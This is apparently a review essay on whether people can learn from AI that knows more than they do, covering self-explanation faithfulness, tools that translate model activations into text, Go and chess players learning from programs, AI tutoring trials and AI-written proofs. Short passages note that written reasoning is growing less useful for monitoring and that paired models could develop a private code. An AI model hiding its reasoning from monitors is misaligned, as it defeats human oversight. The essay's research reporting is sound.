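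Larger models explained their own answers more faithfully in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026), which tested ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model judged whether a film review was positive, or whether one sentence followed from another. It then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible. The edit counted as faithful if the model answered differently when given the new text. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

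That trend can't go on for long. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, and at 12 points each, they would add more than 70 points on a scale that ends at 100. The test also rewards general competence. Changing "dull" to "gripping" in a film review will change the answer of almost any model that reads well, so a large model could pass by knowing what people count as praise, without any special knowledge of itself. Having models write edits for each other, like the swapped explanations in the table, would help distinguish self-knowledge from general competence.

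Mayne and colleagues suggest that very small models explain themselves badly, but that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. This would make the results easier to reconcile. The models in the September study were mostly small, so the improvement it found may have been largely among models below that level.

Kalyvas and colleagues also found that telling the model to name the key evidence before editing the text made its explanations less faithful, even though they looked better. The edits more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often.

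Newer models may also write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This leaves researchers with less to check an explanation against, though it doesn't mean the explanation is unfaithful.

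### Turning internal activity into text

Some researchers bypass the model's explanation and translate its internal activity into words. In *LatentQA*, a second language model learns to answer open-ended questions about that activity. Its training examples must pair activity with questions and answers, which is a problem for knowledge the model has and humans lack (M minus H), because no human knows the answers.

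Natural language autoencoders don't need them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, the describer, turns a snapshot of the model's activity into text. The other, the rebuilder, tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the text alone. It is like judging a description of a painting by how well someone who has never seen the painting can copy it from the description. The score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

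$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the snapshot, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average of all snapshots. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of this joint training and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could meet this goal with text that is false or even unreadable. For example, they could develop a private code, as a machine teacher and its learner could. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and added a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable.

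The descriptions do contain real information about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They then rewrote the description to be about a mouse, had the rebuilder turn both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. This worked about half the time, and the model usually ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is the same kind of test as giving the king another way out in the h3 position.

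The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might include a king who doesn't appear in the passage. The theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Even a score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and that fifth could easily include an idea that is hard to put into words.

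A simpler kind of tool lists individual words for the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. In early tests, it identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors did. But it can only output existing words, so an idea without a name would at best appear as several loosely related words.

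In his December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is going better. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that do this translation, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

These tools probably need to be more accurate for teaching than for monitoring. A monitor is useful even if it identifies a problem only roughly, because people can then investigate. A lesson has to get the details right, and the descriptions are weakest on details. In the bishop puzzle, a player who learned only that the move weakens Black's king could still play the queen sacrifice too early and lose.

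## What players and pupils retain after learning with AI

Professional Go players have spent years training with programs that no person can beat, and tournament rules forbid them to use any program during a match. Their games are therefore a large, unplanned test of whether what they learned transfers to unaided play. They could explore the programs as they liked, whereas the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had prepared lessons.

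### Better moves after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, rated more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and used the superhuman program KataGo to give each move a Decision Quality Index, or DQI:

$$\text{DQI}=100-(w_{\text{AI}}-w_{\text{human}})$$

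Here $w_{\text{AI}}$ is the estimated chance of winning, in per cent, after KataGo's preferred move, and $w_{\text{human}}$ is the chance after the player's move. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

Average move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records. The table, calculated from their regression, compares the quality of these new moves with that of all other moves. Quality is given in percentage points of winning chance, relative to the other moves played before AlphaGo.

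| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved by 1.1 points and the others by 0.6, so departing from tradition, which used to hurt a player's game, became nearly harmless. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play. The programs could have led to both the novelty and the better play by showing players which unfamiliar moves work.

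*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examines the first 30 moves of professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. Leela, the first superhuman Go program open to the public, came out in February 2017. Before then, a professional's move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance on average, compared with the best move a program could find. Afterwards the loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Players also made a third fewer errors that cut their winning chance by 10 points or more.

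The programs reached everyone at about the same time, so Choi and colleagues had no clean control group and instead compared groups with different exposure. Players under 27, who probably took up the programs more readily, improved more than older players. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo attracted much less interest. Crazy Stone, an earlier program far weaker than any professional, brought no improvement when it came out in 2015, so extra practice against a computer doesn't seem to be enough. The stronger programs therefore probably caused most of the change.

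### What the programs let players see

AlphaGo's moves were public from 2016, but players could only guess at the plans behind them. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, showed its candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning with each one, and its predicted continuation of the game. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used the year and a half between the two to study which kind of information helps players. They analyzed 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals and found that play barely improved after AlphaGo's victory but improved markedly after Leela Zero's release.

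They also used South Korea's compulsory military service, which cut some young players off from the programs, to compare players with and without access. Only those with access improved significantly after Leela Zero came out.

Shin, Kim and Kim describe this as learning from the AI's reasoning instead of its actions, but a percentage and a list of expected moves don't explain why a move is good. Another difference between Leela Zero and AlphaGo may matter more. Players could run their own games through Leela Zero and find out where they had gone wrong, as they might with a teacher.

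Players still had to come up with the reasons themselves. Their better play is good evidence that they learned something true and can use it unaided, but it isn't good evidence that the programs rely on the same knowledge.

### Understanding or memorised openings

Choi and colleagues found that professionals chose a program's top move more often after 2017, which is evidence that the programs were the source of the improvement. But players might simply have memorised the programs' openings, which would also make their moves match more often.

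In their longer study, Shin and colleagues tested more directly whether players had only memorised the AI's moves. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of all moves, and the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of opening sequences are new by move 21. It even rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

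Shin and colleagues ran two more tests to check whether players' new moves were just copied from AI. In the first, they counted only new moves that KataGo wouldn't have chosen, and players still departed from previously recorded sequences earlier. In the second, they added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that copying an AI would no longer count as novelty, and the trend hardly changed.

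These results make it very unlikely that players were only reciting whole openings. They are weaker evidence that players weren't repeating memorised fragments. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner of the board, and they can repeat one even when the full position is new. Programs also display several good moves at once, so a player who remembered the second-best move would pass the test that excluded the program's first choices.

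The improvement also fades as a game goes on, as it would if players had memorised fragments. In Choi and colleagues' data, younger players' extra gain over older players averaged 0.203 points per move across the first 30 moves but only 0.050 across the first 180, so about two-thirds of the extra gain came in the first 30 moves. They attribute the pattern to uncertainty. Players depend most on rules of thumb when the board is nearly empty, so a program has the most to correct then.

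Shin, Kim and Kim found that professionals improved in roughly their first 50 moves of a game but not after that. They suggest that later positions are too complex, and differ too much from game to game, for players to learn general lessons from them. If so, professionals mainly learned how to handle situations that recur. Much of human expertise probably consists of this skill, but it falls short of the judgement that lets a program play well in entirely new positions.

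Learning from the same few programs may make players more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional games from 2003 to 2021, reports that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. Diversity among players could fall even though their games became more novel compared with past ones, because players can abandon the same old openings together.

### Chess computers as training partners

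Chess players began learning from machines long before the machines were superhuman. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses the uneven spread of early chess computers, which reached Western Europe from 1977 but Soviet players only from 1989. A microchip shortage kept the computers out of the Soviet Union, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game*. The study's data cover more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

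Access to a computer improved people's play, mainly by giving them an opponent when human training partners were scarce. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the results, only players weaker than the computers benefited. That fits the failure of Crazy Stone, which was much weaker than every Go professional.

Players who practised against the computers also did not learn to exploit the mistakes peculiar to people, because the computers didn't make them. Tournament players need that skill as well as knowledge of the best moves, and they may get little practice at it if they train only with a very strong program.

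### Practice with answers and practice with hints

School experiments can randomly assign some students to use an AI and compare them with students who never had it, which the Go and chess studies could not do. These experiments can show whether students learn what an AI teaches. But they use material that people already know, so they can't show whether an AI can pass on something only it knows.

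They can also separate what students learn from how well students do while the AI is available. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured both with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The experiment ran for four 90-minute maths sessions in about 50 classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

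In each session, students practised problems and then took an exam without AI. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which used GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT told to act as a maths tutor. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was also given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was told to give hints rather than answers. The table compares the two AI groups' scores with those of the textbook group.

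| Group | Practice, with the AI | Exam, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Practice scores almost entirely reflected how students performed with help, so they were a poor guide to how much students learned. GPT Base raised practice scores, but its users learned less than students with a textbook. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but produced no clear benefit in the exam.

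Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Suppose a student has to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. If the AI replies that x is 2 or 3, the student can just copy the answer. If it suggests looking for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5, the student still has to find them, and knows what to look for when x² − 7x + 12 = 0 comes up on the exam. A hint does less harm because the student still gets some practice.

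The two versions differed in more than hints. GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and got only about half of them right, so wrong explanations could have caused some of the damage. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which reduces that source of harm but also makes copying the answer more tempting.

The exam came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show what students remembered weeks later. The experiment also covered only about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. Over a longer period, students might learn to use such a tool better, or come to depend on it more.

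### Why newer tutoring trials disagree

Several trials reported in 2026 ran longer, and their results range from clear gains to clear losses. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most favourable school result, from a preregistered trial in Sierra Leone of a feature that coaches students through problems. Google, which makes the feature, ran the trial with Fab AI. Teachers used the feature in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and their students then scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (p = 0.029).

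Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That would put typical progress at only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the comparison reflects how slowly students in those countries usually advance as much as it reflects the tutor's effect.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied low-performing students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some of them used the practice site Khan Academy in their daily remedial maths sessions, along with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches instead of giving answers. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI. Students got the site and the tutor together, so the trial can't isolate the tutor's effect, which was probably small. According to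 Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors*, students mostly ignored the tutor, asked it about other things or tried to get it to give the answer.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some classes at a US university access to an AI tutor built into the course (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and the estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to go to university. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. The trial involved only 30 instructors, so differences in how they teach and grade could also have affected the result.

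*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors developed AI tools for their own classes.

| Trial | How the AI entered the course | Measure | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Teachers used it in half of lessons | Maths test | +0.26 |
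| Oreopoulos and Low | Scheduled practice site, with a tutor students could consult | Maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu and colleagues | Students had access to it | Final grades | −0.37 |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Instructors designed it for their classes | Exams taken without AI | +0.32 |

The two clear gains came where teachers decided how the AI would be used. In Sierra Leone, the average student used it for 15 hours, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee, using the tutor was up to the student. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue is that most students don't use it as a good tutor.

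The effect of an AI tutor also depends on what it replaces. Liu and colleagues found that students with the tutor participated much less in the course's online learning system, by 0.90 standard deviations. If they skipped readings and exercises because they could ask the tutor later, they might have learned less even if its answers were accurate. This resembles what happened with GPT Base, except that those students gave up effort on particular problems rather than other coursework.

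The trials differ in too many other ways for the table to prove any of this. The students ranged from remedial middle schoolers to undergraduates, and the lessons the AI replaced presumably varied widely in quality. The trials also measured learning differently. Final grades can include homework and participation, so a student could get a lower grade without having learned less, or a higher one because an AI did the homework. The 19-university trial avoided this problem by relying mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

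Better evidence comes from changing how students use the same tool. The economist Sebastian Gallegos gave some university students guidance on using their course's AI assistant to learn for the final exam. They used it more like a tutor, scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than students without the guidance, and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. Gallegos concludes that gains come less from adopting an AI than from guidance on how to use it.

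The quality of the AI's teaching may no longer be the main obstacle for familiar material. *StudentBench* (2026) invited about 70,000 randomly selected students from all majors to a study based on the GRE, a postgraduate entrance exam. It randomly assigned participants to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on a later test that the tutors never saw. However, these students had volunteered, while the students in Tennessee had a tutor one click away and mostly didn't use it.

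## Understanding proofs written by AI

School trials use material that teachers already understand. In 2026, however, AI systems proved or disproved famous conjectures before anyone could explain the results well. Nobody seriously doubts the most prominent of these results any more, but people still need to learn why they are right.

### What a computer check guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that software does it instead.

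Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant to prove. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but a different mistake could produce a statement that is true and easy to prove but isn't the intended theorem.

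The Lean code that comes with a paper may not cover the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard discusses 290 results that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, passed a much stricter check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The communities wrote that they looked forward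 to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

A much smaller theorem shows what such a check leaves out. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer can prove this by confirming that it holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². But a child with square tiles can see why it is true. Placing three tiles around two sides of a single tile makes a 2-by-2 square, and placing five more around two sides of that makes a 3-by-3 square. Someone who has seen this can use the same idea to work out how many blocks it takes to enlarge a cube, while knowing only that the computer accepted the proof would not help them do so.

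The mathematician Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He does not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. In the terms used earlier, Lean gives people very good grounds for warranted deference but no direct grasp.

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

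The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move every point of a space using formulas built from addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether the map can be undone near a given point. If the determinant is never zero, any two points that are close enough together land on different spots. The conjecture was that any two points then land on different spots, however far apart they are.

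In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that breaks the rule in three dimensions. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, who checked it with a different proof assistant. With u = 1 + xy, the map is

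$$F(x,y,z)=\big(u^3z+y^2u(4+3xy),\ \ y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\ \ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)$$

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Anyone who can do algebra can finish the check without trusting a computer.

The check doesn't show where the map came from. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a map like this could have well over a thousand non-constant terms, all of which must vanish. Each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the cancellation looks like an extraordinary coincidence, and a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

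Other people had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with as little advanced machinery and as few unexplained coincidences as he could. He starts with ordinary multiplication. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, because any of the three roots can go with the linear factor. So the map that takes a linear polynomial and a quadratic one to their product sends three different pairs to the same cubic.

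But the map can be undone locally. Suppose the linear factor is t − 1 and someone changes both factors slightly, so that the roots of the product become 1.01, 2 and 3. The linear factor's root was 1 and has moved only slightly, so it must now be 1.01. This works as long as the linear and quadratic factors don't share a root. Tao imposes an equation that rules out a shared root and fixes how the two factors are scaled.

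This gives a map that can be undone near every point but not overall. The pairs of polynomials must also form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. A pair has five coefficients, and Tao's equation removes one degree of freedom. He removes another by keeping only the cubics that satisfy a second equation. There are essentially three kinds of second equation to choose from, and exactly one of them gives the required space. Tao can verify this by calculation, but writes that he does "not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

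Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction does produce the coefficients, since expanding it gives the original map after a trivial change of variables. A reader could reasonably find either explanation satisfying or incomplete, depending on what surprised them about the map.

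Tao's account is correct but may not be faithful. It shows how a person could have arrived at the map, and Fable may have found it another way. This matters to someone who wants to learn how to find such examples, which is the skill people lacked, but not to someone who only wants to understand why the conjecture is false.

Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, but he wrote the post for himself, as what he called a digestion exercise. He chose the language of analysis over algebraic geometry because of his own background, so a mathematician with a different background would need a different explanation.

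### Checking by reading, and proving again

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number of pairs to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Checking a proof by reading it requires following each step, so it should give people some understanding that they wouldn't get from running Lean. But a person can follow every step of an argument and still have no idea why anyone would try it.

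In the puzzle 3-SAT, a solver sets n yes/no switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, their running time must still grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

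Simplifying an AI's proof is better evidence that people learned from it than successfully checking it, because they can't simplify a proof by passively agreeing with each step. In that way it resembles a transfer test. But if an AI did the simplifying, the shorter proof shows what the AI can do, not what people learned.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only on a certain line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the number of primes up to any point stays as close as possible to a known estimate.

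Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and announced it in a four-page note. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge supplied some of the early ideas, but Claude then took the argument into parts of number theory he hadn't mastered, and he couldn't yet explain all of the proof when he announced it.

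The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came without a paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the length as more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. He also said he couldn't have produced anything readable and that most of the argument would probably turn out to be unnecessary.

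He was right about the second point. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems that was more than 200 times shorter. Readable accounts appeared even sooner. Rubinstein (2026), working with Claude, Codex and Gemini, published *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 164-page guide, the day after the announcement and extended it to 265 pages the next day. In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on all of this work.

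| Version | Date in 2026 | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | 20 November | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein, with three AI systems | 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Sernau, colleagues and Claude, in Lean | 25 November | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a readable edition | Nothing |
| Holtz | 2 December | A short derivation | The key arithmetic bound |

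The complete versions are computer code, and the versions meant for people have gaps, which seem to fall in the same place. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean files, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate is that a certain sum over the primes stays below a ceiling throughout very long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there are none there, and the zeta function's mirror symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

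Number theorists have long known how to take those last two steps, but the estimate is new. It relies on theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, but links them in chains of about √x steps, or roughly a thousand for numbers up to a million. Rubinstein derives the hypothesis from an inequality of this kind, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. The guide lists the ingredients it takes from the Lean files. Holtz rewrites the remaining estimate in a cleaner form but doesn't derive the bound it needs.

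So after twelve days, the readable accounts best explained what mathematicians were already equipped to understand. For the rest, readers had to trust the computer. Twelve days is very little time for a result of this size, so this isn't evidence that the estimate is beyond people. Mathematicians are certainly interested. Plus' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

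### What a proof is for

Many mathematicians think a proof is more than a means of finding out what is true, so they don't consider the work on the Riemann hypothesis finished just because the checkers accepted the proof. Twenty-five Fields medallists explained why in a declaration in September 2026, which had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Yicai's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarizes their argument in detail in Chinese.

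Mathematicians have used open problems as landmarks. Solving one usually meant that somebody had found a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until it could appear in a textbook. An AI company that uses open problems as a benchmark can get solutions without anyone discussing or simplifying the ideas behind them. The medallists accept that an AI can have correct and original ideas, but think mathematicians still need to develop those ideas and connect them to the rest of mathematics. They also worry about training, since supervisors give students problems partly to help them develop the abilities they need for research.

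The mathematician Timothy Gowers opens *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) with a story that illustrates this last point. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but while looking at the gaps between cubes he found a pattern. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37, those numbers differ by 12 and 18, and those differ by 6. Repeating this with nth powers always ends in the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He learned this because he didn't have the answer to the original problem. An AI that provides a finished proof can take away that kind of practice, much as GPT Base did for the students who copied its solutions.

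Concern about results arriving faster than explanations is older than AI. The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Thurston thought they left because he had written for people who already shared his background and others had little to gain from watching him collect theorems, not because the subject was exhausted. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to give people the ideas and tools to join in. David Bessis takes up Thurston's view in *Mathematica* (2024), which treats written proofs mainly as a way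 of changing a reader's intuition.

Thurston's case is the closest precedent for the situation in 2026, since he was far ahead of other mathematicians and all his theorems were correct. It is also encouraging, because the second attempt went better with the same prover and the same audience. But Thurston chose to change how he worked, and he knew what his colleagues were missing because he could talk to them.

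De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof has to be intelligible and shareable, and has to give people insight. They value proofs because anyone can, in principle, go through one and be convinced without taking another person's word for it, which nobody can do with seventeen million lines of code.

Their point about trust is sound, but their definition is awkward. It implies that if people come to understand the estimate behind the Riemann hypothesis by studying the Lean files, the same files will become a proof. It seems simpler to call them a proof now and say that nobody has yet learned much from them.

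In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician and AI researcher Timothy Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects the objections to become less convincing over time. What counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen writes that interpreting what an AI produces may likewise take many people, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw. But each part of the classification had an author who understood it, so a reader who got stuck could find someone to ask, whereas none of the people interpreting the Riemann proof understood its hardest part at first.

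### Shorter proofs and clearer ones

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a computer program, thinks much of the difficulty in understanding these proofs comes from their length. His *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) describes understanding a program as recognising familiar patterns and replacing each with a name. The same can work for proofs. Repeating a 40-line argument 100 times takes 4,000 lines, while stating it once and citing it by name each time takes about 140. Concepts that mathematicians already share add no extra lines, because their definitions are in the library. An AI that never introduces definitions will therefore write proofs that are longer than necessary and harder to follow.

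The Riemann proof supports this up to a point, since rewriting removed more than 99% of it. But Sernau's team posted two editions, and the readable one is about four times as long as the compact one. Shortening a proof past a certain point seems to make it harder to read, because people need intermediate steps and reasons for taking them, which a computer can do without. Letovsky allows that there may be criteria other than size. Compression also helps least with an idea that is new and occurs only once, and some knowledge may have no short description.

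AI can also make AI-written proofs easier to read. Most or all of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts, according to comments that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to a problem. Someone referred to in the comments as Lance, apparently Fortnow, asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. Another question in the comments was why OpenAI hadn't done the same. If one request was enough, part of the problem was that OpenAI published the papers before anyone had tried to make them clear.

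Rubinstein's guide is stronger evidence, because one person probably could not have written 265 pages on an unfamiliar proof in two days without help. AI also helped Tao check his calculations and Sernau's team shorten the proof. In each case, though, a mathematician was in charge and decided what needed explaining.

The checkers accepted the Lean proof, but they didn't check the AI's English explanation of it. The explanation could give the wrong reason for a true theorem, and readers might not notice, because they already know the theorem is true. Rubinstein's numbered hypotheses are a good defence against this, since they let a reader see exactly where the explanation stops. Mathematicians could go further and have Lean check each claim in an explanation separately. The atlas of the Riemann proof already does this for the final steps, where Lean confirms that the result follows if the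 hard estimate is true.

That would show that an explanation is correct but not that anyone had learned from it. The evidence on learning in these cases is all anecdotal. A controlled study could give some mathematicians only the original proof of a new result and others the proof and an AI-written explanation, then ask both groups to prove something related without help. For the Jacobian counterexample, the task might be to build a second map of the same kind from other polynomials, because a reader who had only checked the arithmetic would not know how to start.

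## Whether teaching gets worse as the capability gap grows

Mathematicians could explain the Jacobian counterexample within weeks, but twelve days after the Riemann proof appeared, the readable accounts still left out its hardest step. If AI systems pull further ahead, more of what they know may be as hard to explain as the Riemann proof. Teaching could suffer because learners lack the concepts a lesson depends on, because the knowledge has no short description, or because the teacher misjudges what learners find hard. A teacher can supply missing concepts or find out more about its learners, but it can't shorten knowledge that has no shorter description.

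### When the learner lacks a concept

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner who watches an expert act, works out what the expert seems to value, and tries to achieve the same. What the expert values depends on features of the situation, and the learner may not see all of them.

Suppose the value of a chess position is 0.6 times White's lead in material, plus 0 times the number of moves played, plus 0.8 times the safety of White's king. The learner sees material and the move count but has no concept of king safety. Two positions can then look identical to the learner while their values differ by 0.8 for every unit of king safety. Haug and colleagues call this number the teaching risk:

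$$\rho(A;w)=\max_{Av=0,\ \|v\|\le 1} w^\top v$$

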